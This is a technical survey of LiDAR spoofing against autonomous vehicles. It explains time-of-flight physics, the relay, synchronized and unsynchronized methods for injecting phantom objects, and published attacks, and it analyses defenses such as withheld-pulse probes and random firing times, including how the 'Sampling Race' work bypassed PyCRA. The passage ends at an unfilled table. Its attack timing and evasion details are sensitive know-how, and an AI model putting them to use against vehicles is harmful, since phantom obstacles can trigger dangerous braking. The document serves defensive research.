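# Detecting phantom objects in LiDAR data from the limits on an attacker's laser hardware and timing

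## How does a phantom object get into LiDAR data, and what must the attacker's equipment achieve?

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. A LiDAR on a vehicle fires short infrared pulses in many directions, times the reflections from surrounding surfaces, and assembles the results into a three-dimensional picture several times a second. Almost all robotaxi services rely on it to find other vehicles and pedestrians.

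A LiDAR sensor has to accept light from outside, so an attacker can shine well-timed laser pulses into it and make it record points where there is only air. If those points resemble a car or a wall, the vehicle may brake. The non-existent object is called a phantom, and the device that produces it is a spoofer. Both spoofers and sensors have improved a great deal since the first public demonstration of spoofing in 2015. Whether a defender can detect a phantom depends on what the spoofer still cannot do, and many of those limits come from how the sensor measures time.

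### Measuring distance by timing light

A pulsed LiDAR fires, waits for the echo and notes the time of flight, t. With c for the speed of light, the distance is

d = c × t / 2

The division by two accounts for the light travelling to the object and back. Light covers about 30 cm in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a timing error of 1 ns moves the measured point by 15 cm. The echo from a car 20 m ahead arrives after about 133 ns.

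The sensor gets each point's direction from the angle at which its own laser pointed when it fired, and combines this with the distance to place the point. In a rotating LiDAR, the type that most attack research has used, a column of lasers spins about a vertical axis. The points from one complete scan, called a frame, form a point cloud, which an object detector, usually a neural network, searches for cars and people. The usual target has been the VLP-16, a 16-laser Velodyne model with a range of 100 m. Newer LiDARs may steer the beam with a tiny mirror or light up the whole scene in one flash. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), a study of nine models, points out that they still fire laser light and time its return.

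Plain pulses look alike, so a LiDAR sensor cannot tell from an echo alone which pulse caused it. Manufacturers deal with this by limiting when the sensor accepts light. After each pulse, it does so only for as long as light needs to reach the edge of its range and return. This receiving window lasts (2 × 100 m) / (3 × 10⁸ m/s), or about 667 ns, for a 100 m sensor, and about 1.33 microseconds for a 200 m sensor. The sensor then ignores all incoming light for a dead time before it fires the next pulse. The VLP-16 fires successive pulses at least 2.3 microseconds apart (the firing interval), so it ignores incoming light most of the time. A fake pulse that arrives in the dead time has no effect.

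The sensor also detects light only from the direction it faces. *Illusion and Dazzle* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) calculates that the receiving angle could in principle be as narrow as 0.0048 degrees, which is how far a LiDAR spinning 20 times a second turns during the 667 ns it waits for an echo. The paper reports a measured angle of about 2.0 degrees on a VLP-16, some four hundred times wider. Some of the extra width is useful because a narrower opening reduces sensitivity and leaves no margin for manufacturing tolerances, but the width also keeps a spoofer standing in one place in view for many successive pulses.

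A single pulse can produce several echoes, for instance when it clips the edge of one object and continues to another. The VLP-16 can be set to report the last echo, the strongest, or two per direction. A fake pulse must be brighter than the real reflection to replace it in the "strongest" setting, but can replace it in the "last" setting by arriving later. Brightness is seldom the obstacle, at least at short range, because LiDAR receivers have to detect faint scattered light, and Shin and colleagues note that a laser shining straight into a receiver is far stronger than that.

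### Three ways of sending false echoes

The usual spoofer consists of a light detector, a delay circuit and a laser. When the detector picks up a pulse from the LiDAR, the circuit waits for a chosen time and then triggers the laser to fire back. The delay determines how far away the fake point appears. The attacker controls the point's direction less directly, because the LiDAR assigns the point whatever angle it is facing at that moment. To move a fake point sideways or up, the spoofer has to respond to a different pulse. To create a phantom with a recognizable shape, it therefore has to fire a train of laser pulses, each responding to a particular LiDAR pulse with its own delay.

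The simplest spoofing attack is a relay, which sends the received pulse back after an added delay. It does not predict later pulses, so the phantom always appears farther from the LiDAR than the spoofer.

Synchronized spoofing removes that restriction. Here the detected pulse serves as a clock signal: it tells the attacker where the LiDAR is in its scan, and the spoofer then fires at moments predicted from the known scan pattern. Each fake point can land at a chosen distance, including one nearer than the spoofer. The method depends on a pattern that repeats, and on the attacker knowing it. The second condition is weak. *ATLAS*, a benchmark for testing perception software against such attacks, assumes that *ATLAS* (2026) attackers need only publicly available scan patterns, and anyone can buy a copy of the sensor and measure it. (The older literature can confuse here. Shin and colleagues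 called their method "spoofing by relaying", although it relied on predicting later pulses, and later authors class it as synchronized.)

The third method uses no detector. The spoofer fires so rapidly that some of its pulses are bound to fall into the receiving windows, at moments unrelated to the LiDAR's own firing. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as complete randomization of the point cloud. Attackers use this unsynchronized firing mainly to hide real objects in noise, but it is also the only option left for creating phantoms when they cannot predict the next pulse. Sato and colleagues fell back on it when they tested newer sensors in 2023. It produces fake points, sometimes a great many, but the attacker does not choose their distances.

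### From a copied wall to a stopped vehicle

Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues carried out the first attack and published it in 2015 as *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. They targeted an ibeo LUX 3, an automotive LiDAR with a range of 200 m, which faced a wall one metre away. By relaying its pulses, they produced echoes at 20 and 50 m, and with a more elaborate setup they made copies of the wall appear at 40, 50 and 70 m. The sensor's tracking software classed the copies as large unknown objects and occasionally as cars. The researchers put the cost of the hardware below US$60, though they used laboratory pulse generators for the timing in the spoofing test.

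All the tests took place indoors at very short range, and no fake point appeared closer than 20 m. Petit and colleagues attributed this limit to a 64 ns delay in their cables and circuits. By the round-trip formula, 64 ns accounts for only about 10 m, so something else must have contributed.

Shin and colleagues moved to the VLP-16 and predicted its pulses to place fake points between the sensor and a spoofer 12 m away. They never got more than ten points at once, all in a horizontal line. They argued that this was enough to be a concern because ten points spanned two degrees, which at 55 m is 1.9 m, nearly the width of a car. But they did not run an object detector on the points.

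In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested whether spoofed points could make driving software detect an obstacle that wasn't there. With better optics and a faster laser, they could place about 100 points, 60 of them reliably, in a sector 8 degrees wide. They merged such points into road recordings from California and ran them through Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo detected no obstacle when they replayed the recorded attacks, rotated them to 100 different angles, or tried 100 random shapes. It detected a phantom only when they used full knowledge of its neural network to calculate where each point should go. Ordinary optimization succeeded in about 30% of cases, and combining it with a broad search over starting positions raised this to around 75%.

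A year later Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, showed that the attacker did not need such inside knowledge. They assumed the attacker could add at most 200 points within 10 degrees, whereas a real car close ahead returns about 2,000. Their phantoms imitated real cars that return few points because other objects partly hide them. These phantoms fooled three different designs of object detector about 80% of the time.

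Both results combined real laser measurements with real road scenes, but only in software. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues ran a more realistic test in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), attacking a small self-driving vehicle on a private road. The vehicle, travelling at up to 15 km/h under Autoware, another open-source driving system, stopped in front of a phantom wall and stayed there while the attack lasted. The test is weaker evidence about neural networks than the earlier work, because this vehicle found obstacles by grouping neighbouring points, a method that treats any dense enough clump as an obstacle, whatever its shape.

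### The threat model, and why 5 to 10 metres matters

*Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses "appearing attack" for an attack that makes a LiDAR system detect an object that does not exist. Other authors call this "object injection". *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used "appearing attack" for printed patterns that make a camera-based detector report an object of the attacker's choice, and "hiding attack" for the opposite.

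The attacker in these studies works from outside the vehicle and has no access to its electronics. The spoofer may be at the roadside, in a car ahead, or in a car in the next lane. Matching the victim's speed makes aiming much easier because the target hardly moves relative to the laser. A roadside attack is harder to carry out but requires less of the attacker in other ways, and *ATLAS* still assumes one in 2026. Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more. Cao and colleagues give the attacker the complete object detector, while Sun and colleagues assume no knowledge of it. Xiao and colleagues, who are designing a defense, assume full knowledge and allow up to 200 fake points at any position and brightness. That limit was generous in 2020, but later spoofers have injected thousands of points.

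Most of this work focuses on phantoms just in front of the vehicle. Cao and colleagues aim for about 5 m, and Sun and colleagues for 5 to 8 m. Xiao and colleagues count a phantom as a sufficient threat only if it is 5 to 10 m away, because a vehicle can easily steer around something farther off. Two situations recur in this work. On a highway, a phantom car that suddenly appears ahead triggers emergency braking, and the driver behind may have no time to react. At a traffic light, a phantom in front of a waiting vehicle holds up that vehicle and the traffic behind it after the light turns green. Cao and colleagues produced both responses in Apollo's simulator.

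The 5 to 10 m rule is right for a waiting vehicle but looks too narrow for one moving at speed. A car at 60 mph (97 km/h) needs about 55 m to brake, according to the British government figure that Shin and colleagues cite, so a phantom at that range leaves no time to check whether it is real. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, judge that phantoms closer than 5 m are still difficult to produce against modern sensors and robust detectors. But they add that a phantom at medium range that appears to move can lead the vehicle's software to predict a collision and brake hard. A defense that examines only the nearest 10 m would miss this phantom.

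Still, the close phantoms that leave the victim the least room to react are also the hardest to fake well, which helps the defender. The nearer a real car is, the more points it returns and the wider the angle it fills, so the attacker has more to imitate.

### What the spoofer has to get right

Matching the LiDAR's wavelength is the easiest requirement for the attacker to meet, because suitable lasers are easy to buy. Seven of the nine LiDARs in the 2023 study by Sato and colleagues work at 905 nm, and the other two work at 860 and 865 nm.

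Attackers did not have to reproduce a special pulse pattern on earlier LiDARs either. Petit and colleagues concluded from their relay that the ibeo sensor does not encode its pulses, and Shin and colleagues found that the VLP-16 sends a single plain pulse. Some newer LiDARs mark their pulses and reject echoes without the mark (pulse fingerprinting). Others vary the firing interval unpredictably (timing randomization), so an attacker cannot predict when the next pulse will fire, which synchronized spoofing requires. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another, as *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* notes, so neither was designed to withstand a deliberate attack.

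Faking a specific shape demands more of the equipment. Cao's and Sun's attacks both assume that the spoofer can reproduce a pattern selected beforehand. Sato and colleagues named this ability chosen pattern injection and, in 2023, were the first to measure it. On the VLP-16, their fake points missed the intended distance by about 10 cm within a frame, and the position shifted by about 35 cm between frames. At 15 cm per nanosecond, those are timing errors of roughly 0.7 and 2.3 ns, which are small enough to produce a recognizable car. The same equipment could not produce one on the VLP-32c, a sister model that fires two lasers at once, because each attack pulse created two points at the same distance, a defect that distorts a car more than a flat wall.

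The attacker must also keep the laser aimed at the LiDAR. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which proposes hiding malware inside the sensor instead, argues that spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it needs precise aiming, tight synchronization and continuous interaction. That is a fair description of most published attacks. Among the earlier physical attacks that Sato and colleagues reviewed for their 2025 driving tests, the fastest target moved at 5 km/h and the longest range was 15 m. But their own system, which finds the LiDAR by its infrared glow and turns the laser with a motor, aimed at a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 m away. Against a VLP-32c at that speed, it injected about 1,000 points on average when the phantom wall was 20 to 30 m ahead of the car, and about 410 in the last 10 m. They describe the system as costly, so a defender who relies on aiming being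 difficult is assuming that the attacker can't afford such a system.

The table sorts the requirements by origin, since a limit set by physics will outlast one that a better laser or motor can remove.

| What the attacker needs | Where the need comes from | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Light at the LiDAR's wavelength, bright enough to register | Sensor design | The manufacturer chooses the wavelength and the optical filter. Meeting the need is cheap. |
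| Arrival within the receiving window | Physics and sensor design | The speed of light and the sensor's range fix the length of the window. The firing schedule decides whether an attacker can predict when it opens. |
| A matching pulse pattern | Sensor design | The need exists only where the LiDAR marks its pulses and checks the echoes. |
| Enough fake points | Physics, sensor design and cost | Geometry sets how many points a real object would return. The receiving angle, the laser and the optics limit how many a spoofer can supply, and the object detector decides how few will pass. |
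| A stable shape | Cost and sensor design | Precise electronics reduce the timing error, at 15 cm per nanosecond. Random firing times or simultaneous lasers spoil the shape even for a precise spoofer. |
| Continuous aim at the sensor | Physics and cost | Light has to reach a small receiver along a clear line of sight. Following that receiver on a moving car takes expensive tracking equipment. |

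## Can a LiDAR catch an attacker who reacts late or fires on a guess?

A relay waits for the LiDAR's pulse before it responds, whereas synchronized spoofing predicts the pulse. Waiting delays the false echo, which the LiDAR measures as extra distance. Predicting avoids this delay, but the attacker then has to fire before anyone outside the sensor can know whether the LiDAR sent a pulse. A LiDAR could expose such an attacker by occasionally withholding a pulse. Researchers proposed this check in 2015, the year of the first spoofing demonstration, and have since tried it on other sensors, though apparently never on a LiDAR.

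### The limit set by the speed of light

Suppose a spoofer stands at distance s. The LiDAR's pulse takes s/c to reach it, the spoofer adds a delay δ, and the fake pulse takes another s/c to travel back. The LiDAR measures a time of flight of 2s/c + δ and places the point at

l = s + cδ / 2

Turned around, this gives the delay that Shin and colleagues use for an ideal relay:

δ = 2(l − s) / c

A relay cannot send a pulse back before receiving it, so its delay δ cannot be negative and its phantom cannot appear closer than the spoofer (l ≥ s).

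If a spoofer is 12 m from the LiDAR and the attacker wants a phantom at 8 m, the formula gives 2 × (8 − 12) / (3 × 10⁸), or −27 ns. An echo from a real object at 8 m would return about 53 ns after the LiDAR fires. The fake pulse takes 40 ns to reach the LiDAR, so it has to leave the spoofer 13 ns after the LiDAR fires. By then the LiDAR's pulse has covered only 4 of the 12 metres to the spoofer, so the attacker has to predict the pulse before it arrives.

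The farther the attacker is from the LiDAR, the earlier a fake pulse has to leave. The motorized spoofer in the 2025 driving tests could still aim at a moving car from 110 m. At that distance, a fake pulse for a point 25 m from the LiDAR has to leave 200 ns before the LiDAR fires.

The detector, cables and laser circuit in a real relay add delay, so the nearest phantom it can create is farther from the victim than an ideal relay's would be. The 64 ns delay that Petit and colleagues reported adds about 10 m. Shin and colleagues remark that the most threatening object in such an attack is the attacker, who is closer to the victim than the phantom is.

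That remark fits an attacker driving ahead in the same lane better than one at the roadside. On a bend, the line from the LiDAR through a roadside spoofer can cross the lane ahead. The phantom also may not have to lie in the spoofer's direction. When Shin and colleagues shone a strong continuous light at an angle onto the VLP-16's curved cover, fake points appeared in other directions. They expected laser pulses to do the same, but had no pulsed laser strong enough to test it. If they are right, an attacker in the next lane could place a phantom in the victim's lane.

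The receiving window also limits how late an attacker can fire. A LiDAR with a 100 m range has a 667 ns window. Light takes 80 ns to travel to a spoofer 12 m away and back, which leaves the spoofer 587 ns to respond. Petit and colleagues considered shortening the window to give attackers less time. On their sensor, halving the window would also have halved the range from 200 to 100 m, a large loss for removing only the farthest phantoms.

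The table applies the formula to four cases.

| Spoofer at | Phantom at | Delay to add | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 8 m | −27 ns | Prediction |
| 110 m | 25 m | −567 ns | Prediction |
| 5 m | 8 m | 20 ns | A relay with less than 20 ns of processing delay |
| 12 m | 55 m | 287 ns | A relay, even a fairly slow one |

The 55 m in the last row is the braking distance from 60 mph. So the speed of light rules out relays for most of the close phantoms that attack research has focused on, but a relay could still create a phantom that makes a car brake hard on a highway.

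### Predicting the next pulse

Shin and colleagues could place points in front of their spoofer because the VLP-16 fires at regular intervals. Each of its lasers fires about every 55 microseconds, and the researchers found that this interval did not change over time or with distance.

The LiDAR's beam spreads as it travels, so the spoofer's detector picks up some pulses aimed slightly to one side of it, starting a few intervals before the LiDAR faces it directly. The attacker starts a clock at the first of these pulses. To put a point at 8 m from a distance of 12 m, the attacker has to send the fake pulse a whole number of intervals later, minus 27 ns. One interval is about two thousand times as long as 27 ns, so the total wait is positive even though the delay relative to the imitated pulse is negative.

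Processing delay matters much less in synchronized spoofing than in a relay, which needs fast electronics. Synchronized spoofing relies instead on a constant delay, which the attacker can measure once in advance and offset by starting that much earlier.

The method depends on knowing the interval very precisely. Shin and colleagues calculated it from the specification, but their value was off by about half a percent, or 260 ns. That error would misplace a point by 39 m after a single interval, so they had to measure the true value. They suggested that manufacturers vary the interval slightly and electronically, while the LiDAR keeps turning at constant speed. Sato and colleagues note that some newer LiDARs vary their timing.

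Predicting pulses helps an attacker even when the phantom is meant to be distant, because a relay can respond only to pulses that strike its detector. Petit and colleagues calculated that neighbouring pulses were about 1.47 m apart at 100 m from their LiDAR, while the detector's opening measured 5 mm. Most pulses would miss it, so a relay would need several detectors to build a shape. An attacker who predicts can receive one pulse, work out when the others will fire, and inject the missing points. This is less of a problem for relays at shorter range, and they have injected 200 points or more.

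### Sending nothing and checking for a reply

Petit and colleagues proposed that a LiDAR skip certain pulses but keep its receiver on. It should receive no echo of a skipped pulse, so any signal that arrives then may indicate an attack. They thought this would require only a change to the software that controls the laser. They planned to test their countermeasures in later work.

*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) develops the same idea into a general method called PyCRA, first presented in 2015. It applies to active sensors, which send out energy and measure what comes back. In ordinary challenge-response authentication, a computer sends a challenge that only the right party can answer. Objects such as walls and wheels can't answer a challenge, so PyCRA relies on the fact that they can't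 emit a signal of their own.

The sensor multiplies its normal signal A(t) by a switch u(t) that is either 1 or 0, so that it emits

B(t) = u(t) A(t)

At random moments the sensor stops emitting (u = 0). The reflected signal should then fall to zero, so any energy that remains must come from another source. The sensor doesn't share its random choices with anyone, so there is no secret key to distribute or steal.

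An attacker who knows about the method will try to stop transmitting whenever the sensor does. Shoukry and colleagues assume this always takes some time, because no physical device switches off instantly. If the sensor checks quickly enough, it detects what is left of the attacker's signal.

The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade and can hide the attacker's. In one example from the paper, the sensor's signal took fifteen times as long to fade as the attacker's. The detector therefore uses a mathematical model of the sensor to predict how its signal should decay without interference. It subtracts this prediction from the measurement, averages the squared differences over the silent period and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold based on normal noise. After the subtraction, two milliseconds of leftover attack signal stood out clearly.

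The main tests used magnetic encoders, which measure wheel speed for anti-lock brakes. The researchers mounted a toothed ring from a Mazda on a motor and used a second coil as the attacker. The true signal was 71 Hz, and the coil injected a false one that swept from 60 Hz to just over 400 Hz. Over more than 30 experiments, PyCRA detected the attack accurately at 10,000 readings a second if the attacker took at least 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 readings a second, that minimum fell to 100 to 200 microseconds. Shoukry and colleagues surveyed commercial coils and concluded that any coil strong enough for the attack would take much longer than 200 microseconds to stop.

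In another series of more than 90 experiments, the sensor identified the false frequencies and kept reporting the correct wheel speed. This required a longer attacker delay, 10 to 15 ms in most cases. In the third test, PyCRA detected every eavesdropper close enough to a contactless tag reader to pick up the exchange. It measured the energy that the eavesdropper's antenna drew from the reader's field, a method with little bearing on LiDAR spoofing.

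Shoukry and colleagues name LiDAR among the active sensors, and optical sensors among those that the method could protect, but they tested neither.

### What a silent probe could catch in a LiDAR

The delays measured on wheel sensors do not apply to LiDAR. A VLP-16 fires about 29 pulses in 100 microseconds, and the lasers and detectors in spoofers work in nanoseconds. A silent probe would be of little use here if it could catch only attackers who are slow to switch off.

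But to make a pulsed LiDAR register a phantom at 8 m, the spoofer at 12 m has to fire 27 ns before the LiDAR's pulse could reach it. If the LiDAR withholds that pulse, the attacker can't find out until the fake pulse has left, however quickly they react.

How often this would expose an attacker depends on how many fake pulses the phantom needs. The figures that follow are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a LiDAR withholds 1% of its pulses at random, and an attacker fires blindly at 200 predicted moments in one frame, the number of points that Sun and colleagues allowed their attacker. Each fake pulse has a 99% chance of coinciding with a real one. The probability that at least one of them arrives during a silence is

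1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Cao and colleagues could reliably place 60 fake pulses. With that many, the LiDAR has about a 45% chance of catching the attacker in a single frame. A phantom normally appears in more than one frame, so the overall chance is higher.

| Fake pulses per frame | Detected within one frame | Detected within five frames (half a second at 10 frames a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
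| 60 | 45% | 95% |
| 200 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Shoukry and colleagues derive a formula of the same form. If an attacker misjudges each challenge with probability α, then K challenges reveal the attack with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. In both cases, a longer attack is more likely to be detected. In a LiDAR, a bigger phantom is also more likely to be detected because it takes more pulses. Better lasers have let attackers inject far more points, which would make them more likely to fail this particular check. The check would also catch an attacker who fires as fast as possible without synchronizing.

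The illustration assumes that light during a silence always means an attack. PyCRA's simplest detector makes the same assumption, which is reasonable for a wheel sensor enclosed in a car. On a busy road, the light could come from another vehicle's LiDAR. Requiring two hits before raising an alarm would reduce the chance of catching the 200-pulse attacker to about 60% in one frame and 91% over two frames.

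Arrival time could help to separate a synchronized attacker's pulse from a stray one. The attacker's pulse would arrive in the silent window with the same delay as its neighbours, matching the distance of the phantom's surface, whereas a stray pulse could arrive at any point in the window. If the LiDAR sent no light in some direction but recorded a point there at 8 m, level with the back of an apparent car, that point would be hard to explain without an attacker. Echoes of the LiDAR's own earlier pulses should seldom cause confusion. On a VLP-16, the previous pulse left at least 2.3 microseconds before, so only an object more than 345 m away could still be returning its light.

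The LiDAR has to skip pulses unpredictably. Petit and colleagues mention predictable skipping as an option, but an attacker who has studied a copy of the LiDAR could learn the pattern and skip the same pulses.

None of this works against a pure relay, because when the LiDAR withholds a pulse, the relay sends none either. Slow electronics do not expose the relay. They push the phantom farther back, but every fake pulse still follows a real one. An attacker can escape the check whenever the delay in the formula, 2(l − s)/c, is longer than the spoofer's processing delay. In the earlier table, this is true of the phantom at 55 m, and of the one at 8 m if the attacker stands 5 m away with fast enough equipment.

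Distance-bounding protocols, which let a door lock or card reader check that a card is close by, have the same asymmetry. The reader sends unpredictable bits and times the answers. Nobody can answer a bit before it arrives, so a fast answer proves that the responding device is near, and a relay can only make the card seem farther away. This is enough for a card reader, because the fraud is to make a distant card seem near. A LiDAR must also handle things that seem farther away than they are. It also can't use a secret key to verify what it detects, as a reader can with a card, because a pedestrian only reflects the laser light.

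### An attacker who reacts between two readings

A year after PyCRA was first published, members of the Korean group that later attacked the VLP-16 found a way around it (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016). *Sampling Race* starts from two problems with active sensors. The sensor cannot know the right response in advance, and the attacker can receive its signal as clearly as the object does. PyCRA keeps only the timing of its signal changes secret, and the attacker can detect each change as it happens.

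A digital sensor takes readings at intervals and registers nothing between them. Shoukry and colleagues considered 200,000 readings a second feasible for good microcontrollers, which leaves a gap of 5 microseconds between readings. An attacker who notices the drop in the sensor's signal and switches off within that gap leaves no trace in the next reading. The equipment in *Sampling Race* could react in 2.8 microseconds.

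The researchers tried this on a commercial infusion pump's drop counter, which uses infrared light to count drops of medicine. They added PyCRA's check and bypassed it completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. The model-based detector fails in the same way if the attacker's signal fades between two readings. More frequent readings shorten the gap, but the attacker can also buy faster electronics.

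Shoukry and colleagues had developed another obstacle, the confusion phase. After a silence, the sensor resumes at reduced strength and returns to full strength only after a random time. Noise makes it hard for the attacker to tell whether the sensor is on again. An attacker who resumes too early exposes the attack, and one who waits gives the sensor a stretch of clean measurements. The paper proves that, roughly speaking, an attacker who accepts only a tiny risk of a false start has an equally tiny chance of noticing the restart within any fixed short time. Reducing the signal's strength by a factor of β multiplies the attacker's delay by β². The confusion phase makes it harder to notice when the signal returns, but the bypass depends on noticing when it drops. *Sampling Race* counts the confusion phase among the defenses that a fast enough attacker defeats.

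Making LiDAR pulses so faint that an attacker can't be sure of detecting them looks unpromising. The attacker's detector sits directly in the laser beam, while the LiDAR receives only the little light that objects scatter back. A pulse that faint would hardly return a usable echo.

How much of the counterattack applies to a LiDAR depends on where the phantom is. The 2.8 microsecond delay measured on the drop counter is four times as long as the VLP-16's entire receiving window, so a relay that slow would place its points 420 m behind itself, out of range. Nanosecond electronics would remove that obstacle, but only for phantoms behind the spoofer, which silent probes miss anyway. The infusion pump's attacker only had to stop quickly, but an attacker placing a phantom in front of the spoofer has to fire before the pulse is due, too early to notice that it is missing.

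So *Sampling Race* refutes, with a working attack, PyCRA's claim to protect active sensors in general. It does not refute the narrower use of silence to catch an attacker who predicts when a LiDAR will fire. But this second conclusion rests on geometry alone, and an experiment might reveal a weakness that the geometry leaves out, such as a LiDAR whose random choices are easy to guess.

Shin, Son and colleagues recommended using several types of sensor together, or shielding the emitter, the receiver and the measured object from outside signals. A cover could perhaps shield a drop counter, but a LiDAR needs an open view of the road.

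### How much sensing time does silence cost?

In *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the most direct objection to using silent probes on a vehicle. They argue that PyCRA would require switching the LiDAR off at random times, that the vehicle could not sense its surroundings while it was off, and that this is unacceptable in a safety-critical system. They don't quantify the loss of sensing. They propose checking the frequency of the returning light instead.

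The effect of withholding pulses depends on how the LiDAR spreads the gaps. At 10 frames a second, a VLP-16 fires 16 lasers in each of 1,800 directions, or 28,800 pulses per frame. Withholding 1% of them removes 288 points. If these are scattered at random, a nearby car that returns 2,000 points loses about 20, and an object that returns only five loses all of them about once in ten billion frames. The LiDAR scans each missing direction again a tenth of a second later, and the chance that it skips the same pulse in two consecutive frames is one in ten thousand. Perception software has to cope with missing points anyway, because transparent and light-absorbing surfaces often return no echo.

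Taking the same 1% as one continuous silence would leave the LiDAR dark for one millisecond per frame, the timescale that Shoukry and colleagues suggest for a challenge. The LiDAR turns 3.6 degrees in that time, which leaves a gap about 1.3 m wide at 20 m. This is enough to hide a pedestrian for a frame, and a car at 60 mph travels 2.7 m before the next frame. A continuous silence would also be poor at detecting spoofing. If the spoofer's points fill an 8-degree sector, a randomly placed gap would touch that sector in only about 3% of frames, whereas scattered probes have an 87% chance of detection when there are 200 fake pulses. An alert attacker could also stop after the first missing pulse.

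The objection therefore holds for PyCRA as its inventors applied it to wheel sensors, but it is weak against withholding single pulses at random. Petit and colleagues had reached a similar view of their own LiDAR, which scanned 50 times a second. They thought missing a few pulses would hardly affect the resolution, especially at close range.

Another proposed check is far more demanding. The LiDAR would measure each position several times and treat it as unreliable if the distances disagreed, say 40 m, then 10 m, then 150 m. This would expose an attacker who fires at random moments, but not a synchronized attacker who can produce the same distance every time. Taking four measurements per position would reduce a 50 Hz LiDAR to 12.5 Hz, and the software would have to correct for the vehicle's movement between measurements.

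These estimates don't cover how a particular LiDAR behaves when a pulse is missing. Its electronics might not open the receiver unless the laser has fired, or its software might discard the result. Usually only the manufacturer can change that, and nobody appears to have published a trial of silent probes on a working LiDAR.

*Estimation Of Safe Sensor Measurements Of Autonomous System Under Attack* takes the idea further for radar. It applies challenge-response authentication to a simulated car that uses radar to follow another car. When the system detects an attack, it estimates safe measurements from the data instead of only raising an alarm. This matters because a car in traffic cannot just stop using its radar.

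*Who is in Control?* (2020) describes a radar that detects attacks without going silent. The radar changes its signal at random and checks whether the reflections change to match. The detector was trained on 3,000 signals recorded without an attack and reached an accuracy of 98.9%. Hu and colleagues' objection does not apply because the radar keeps measuring throughout.

LiDAR development has moved in the same direction, and the experimental chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) relies on recognizing its own pulses. But marking pulses has the same limit as silent probes. Shin and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that even a random waveform would stop only phantoms nearer than the spoofer, because an attacker can still copy the waveform and send it back late.

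## How well does random firing time break up a phantom?

Timing randomization makes a LiDAR's firing hard to predict without withholding any pulses, and many LiDARs on sale already use it. It puts synchronized fake points at the wrong distance, but it does not stop relays. In simulations, randomization stopped most phantom cars with some object detectors and none with others.

### From a planned shape to scattered points

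The fake pulses for the phantom at 8 m should arrive 53 ns after the LiDAR fires. If the LiDAR fires 20 ns later than the attacker expected, a fake pulse still arrives at the planned moment, but the LiDAR has started its timer late. It therefore measures 33 ns instead of 53 and records a point at 5 m. In general, a timing error of Δt moves the point by c × Δt / 2.

| When the LiDAR fires | Time of flight it measures | Where the fake point appears |
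|---|---|---|
| 100 ns early | 153 ns | 23 m |
| 5 ns early | 58 ns | 8.75 m |
| As predicted | 53 ns | 8 m |
| 5 ns late | 48 ns | 7.25 m |
| 20 ns late | 33 ns | 5 m |
| 100 ns late | None, because the fake pulse arrives before the LiDAR fires | Nowhere |

Random firing time changes only the measured distance to each phantom point, so the point moves along its own beam. A phantom car therefore keeps its outline when seen from the LiDAR. Seen from above, its flat rear becomes a long smear because each point moves by a different amount. Real echoes stay in place because the LiDAR applies the same random delay to its laser and its timer.

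The size of the error also depends on how far ahead the attacker has to predict. An attacker who detects one pulse and targets the next has to guess only one interval. If the intervals vary independently, predicting 100 in a row makes the typical error ten times as large, so 5 ns (0.75 m) becomes 50 ns (7.5 m). A LiDAR that shifts each pulse around a fixed timetable lacks this advantage because the shifts don't accumulate.

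### A remedy for interference

Manufacturers introduced random timing because of interference between LiDARs, which can create a phantom by accident. Two sensors of the same model fire at almost the same interval. If one receives the other's pulses, those pulses can arrive with nearly the same delay many times in a row and form a false surface. Grollius, in a 2023 dissertation on such interference, warns that the wrong distances could cause traffic accidents once LiDARs are everywhere. *Interference Mitigation for Light Detection and Ranging* (2023), a European Patent Office patent record with a priority date of July 2019, describes a LiDAR that emits unevenly spaced pulses.

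When a LiDAR varies the interval between its firings, another LiDAR's pulses arrive with a different delay each time and leave isolated points. Software can discard these points because no neighbouring point lies at a similar distance.

A small variation in firing time, even a poorly randomized one, is enough to deal with interference from a neighbouring LiDAR, because that LiDAR's pulses aren't timed to match the sensor's. Attackers try to predict the firing times, which is why Sato and colleagues urged manufacturers in 2025 to make the randomization as large as possible if it is to work as a security feature.

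### What happened when researchers fired at newer sensors

Most of the evidence on randomization comes from a study that Sato and colleagues first released in 2023 and presented in final form in February 2024. It covered three older Velodyne models and six newer LiDARs. They count five of the newer six as using timing randomization: the Leddar Pixell, Ouster OS1-32, Intel RealSense L515, Livox Horizon and RoboSense Helios 5515. The sixth, the Hesai XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting.

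In the physical part of the study, the researchers recorded the firing intervals with a light detector and an oscilloscope, because data sheets do not give them. They also tested how many fake points they could inject into a LiDAR facing a wall 5 m away indoors. They identified fake points by their brightness, since a laser shining directly into a LiDAR looks far brighter than light reflected off a wall.

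In this test, synchronized spoofing injected 6,523 points on the VLP-16. The researchers had to fire without synchronization on the randomized sensors, so they adjusted the rate to inject as many points as possible. The table gives the results and two values for the spread in distance caused by the varying intervals. The printed values come from the paper, and the recalculated values apply c × Δt / 2 to the intervals in the second column.

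| LiDAR | Measured firing interval | Spread as printed (standard deviation) | Spread recalculated | Points injected by random firing |
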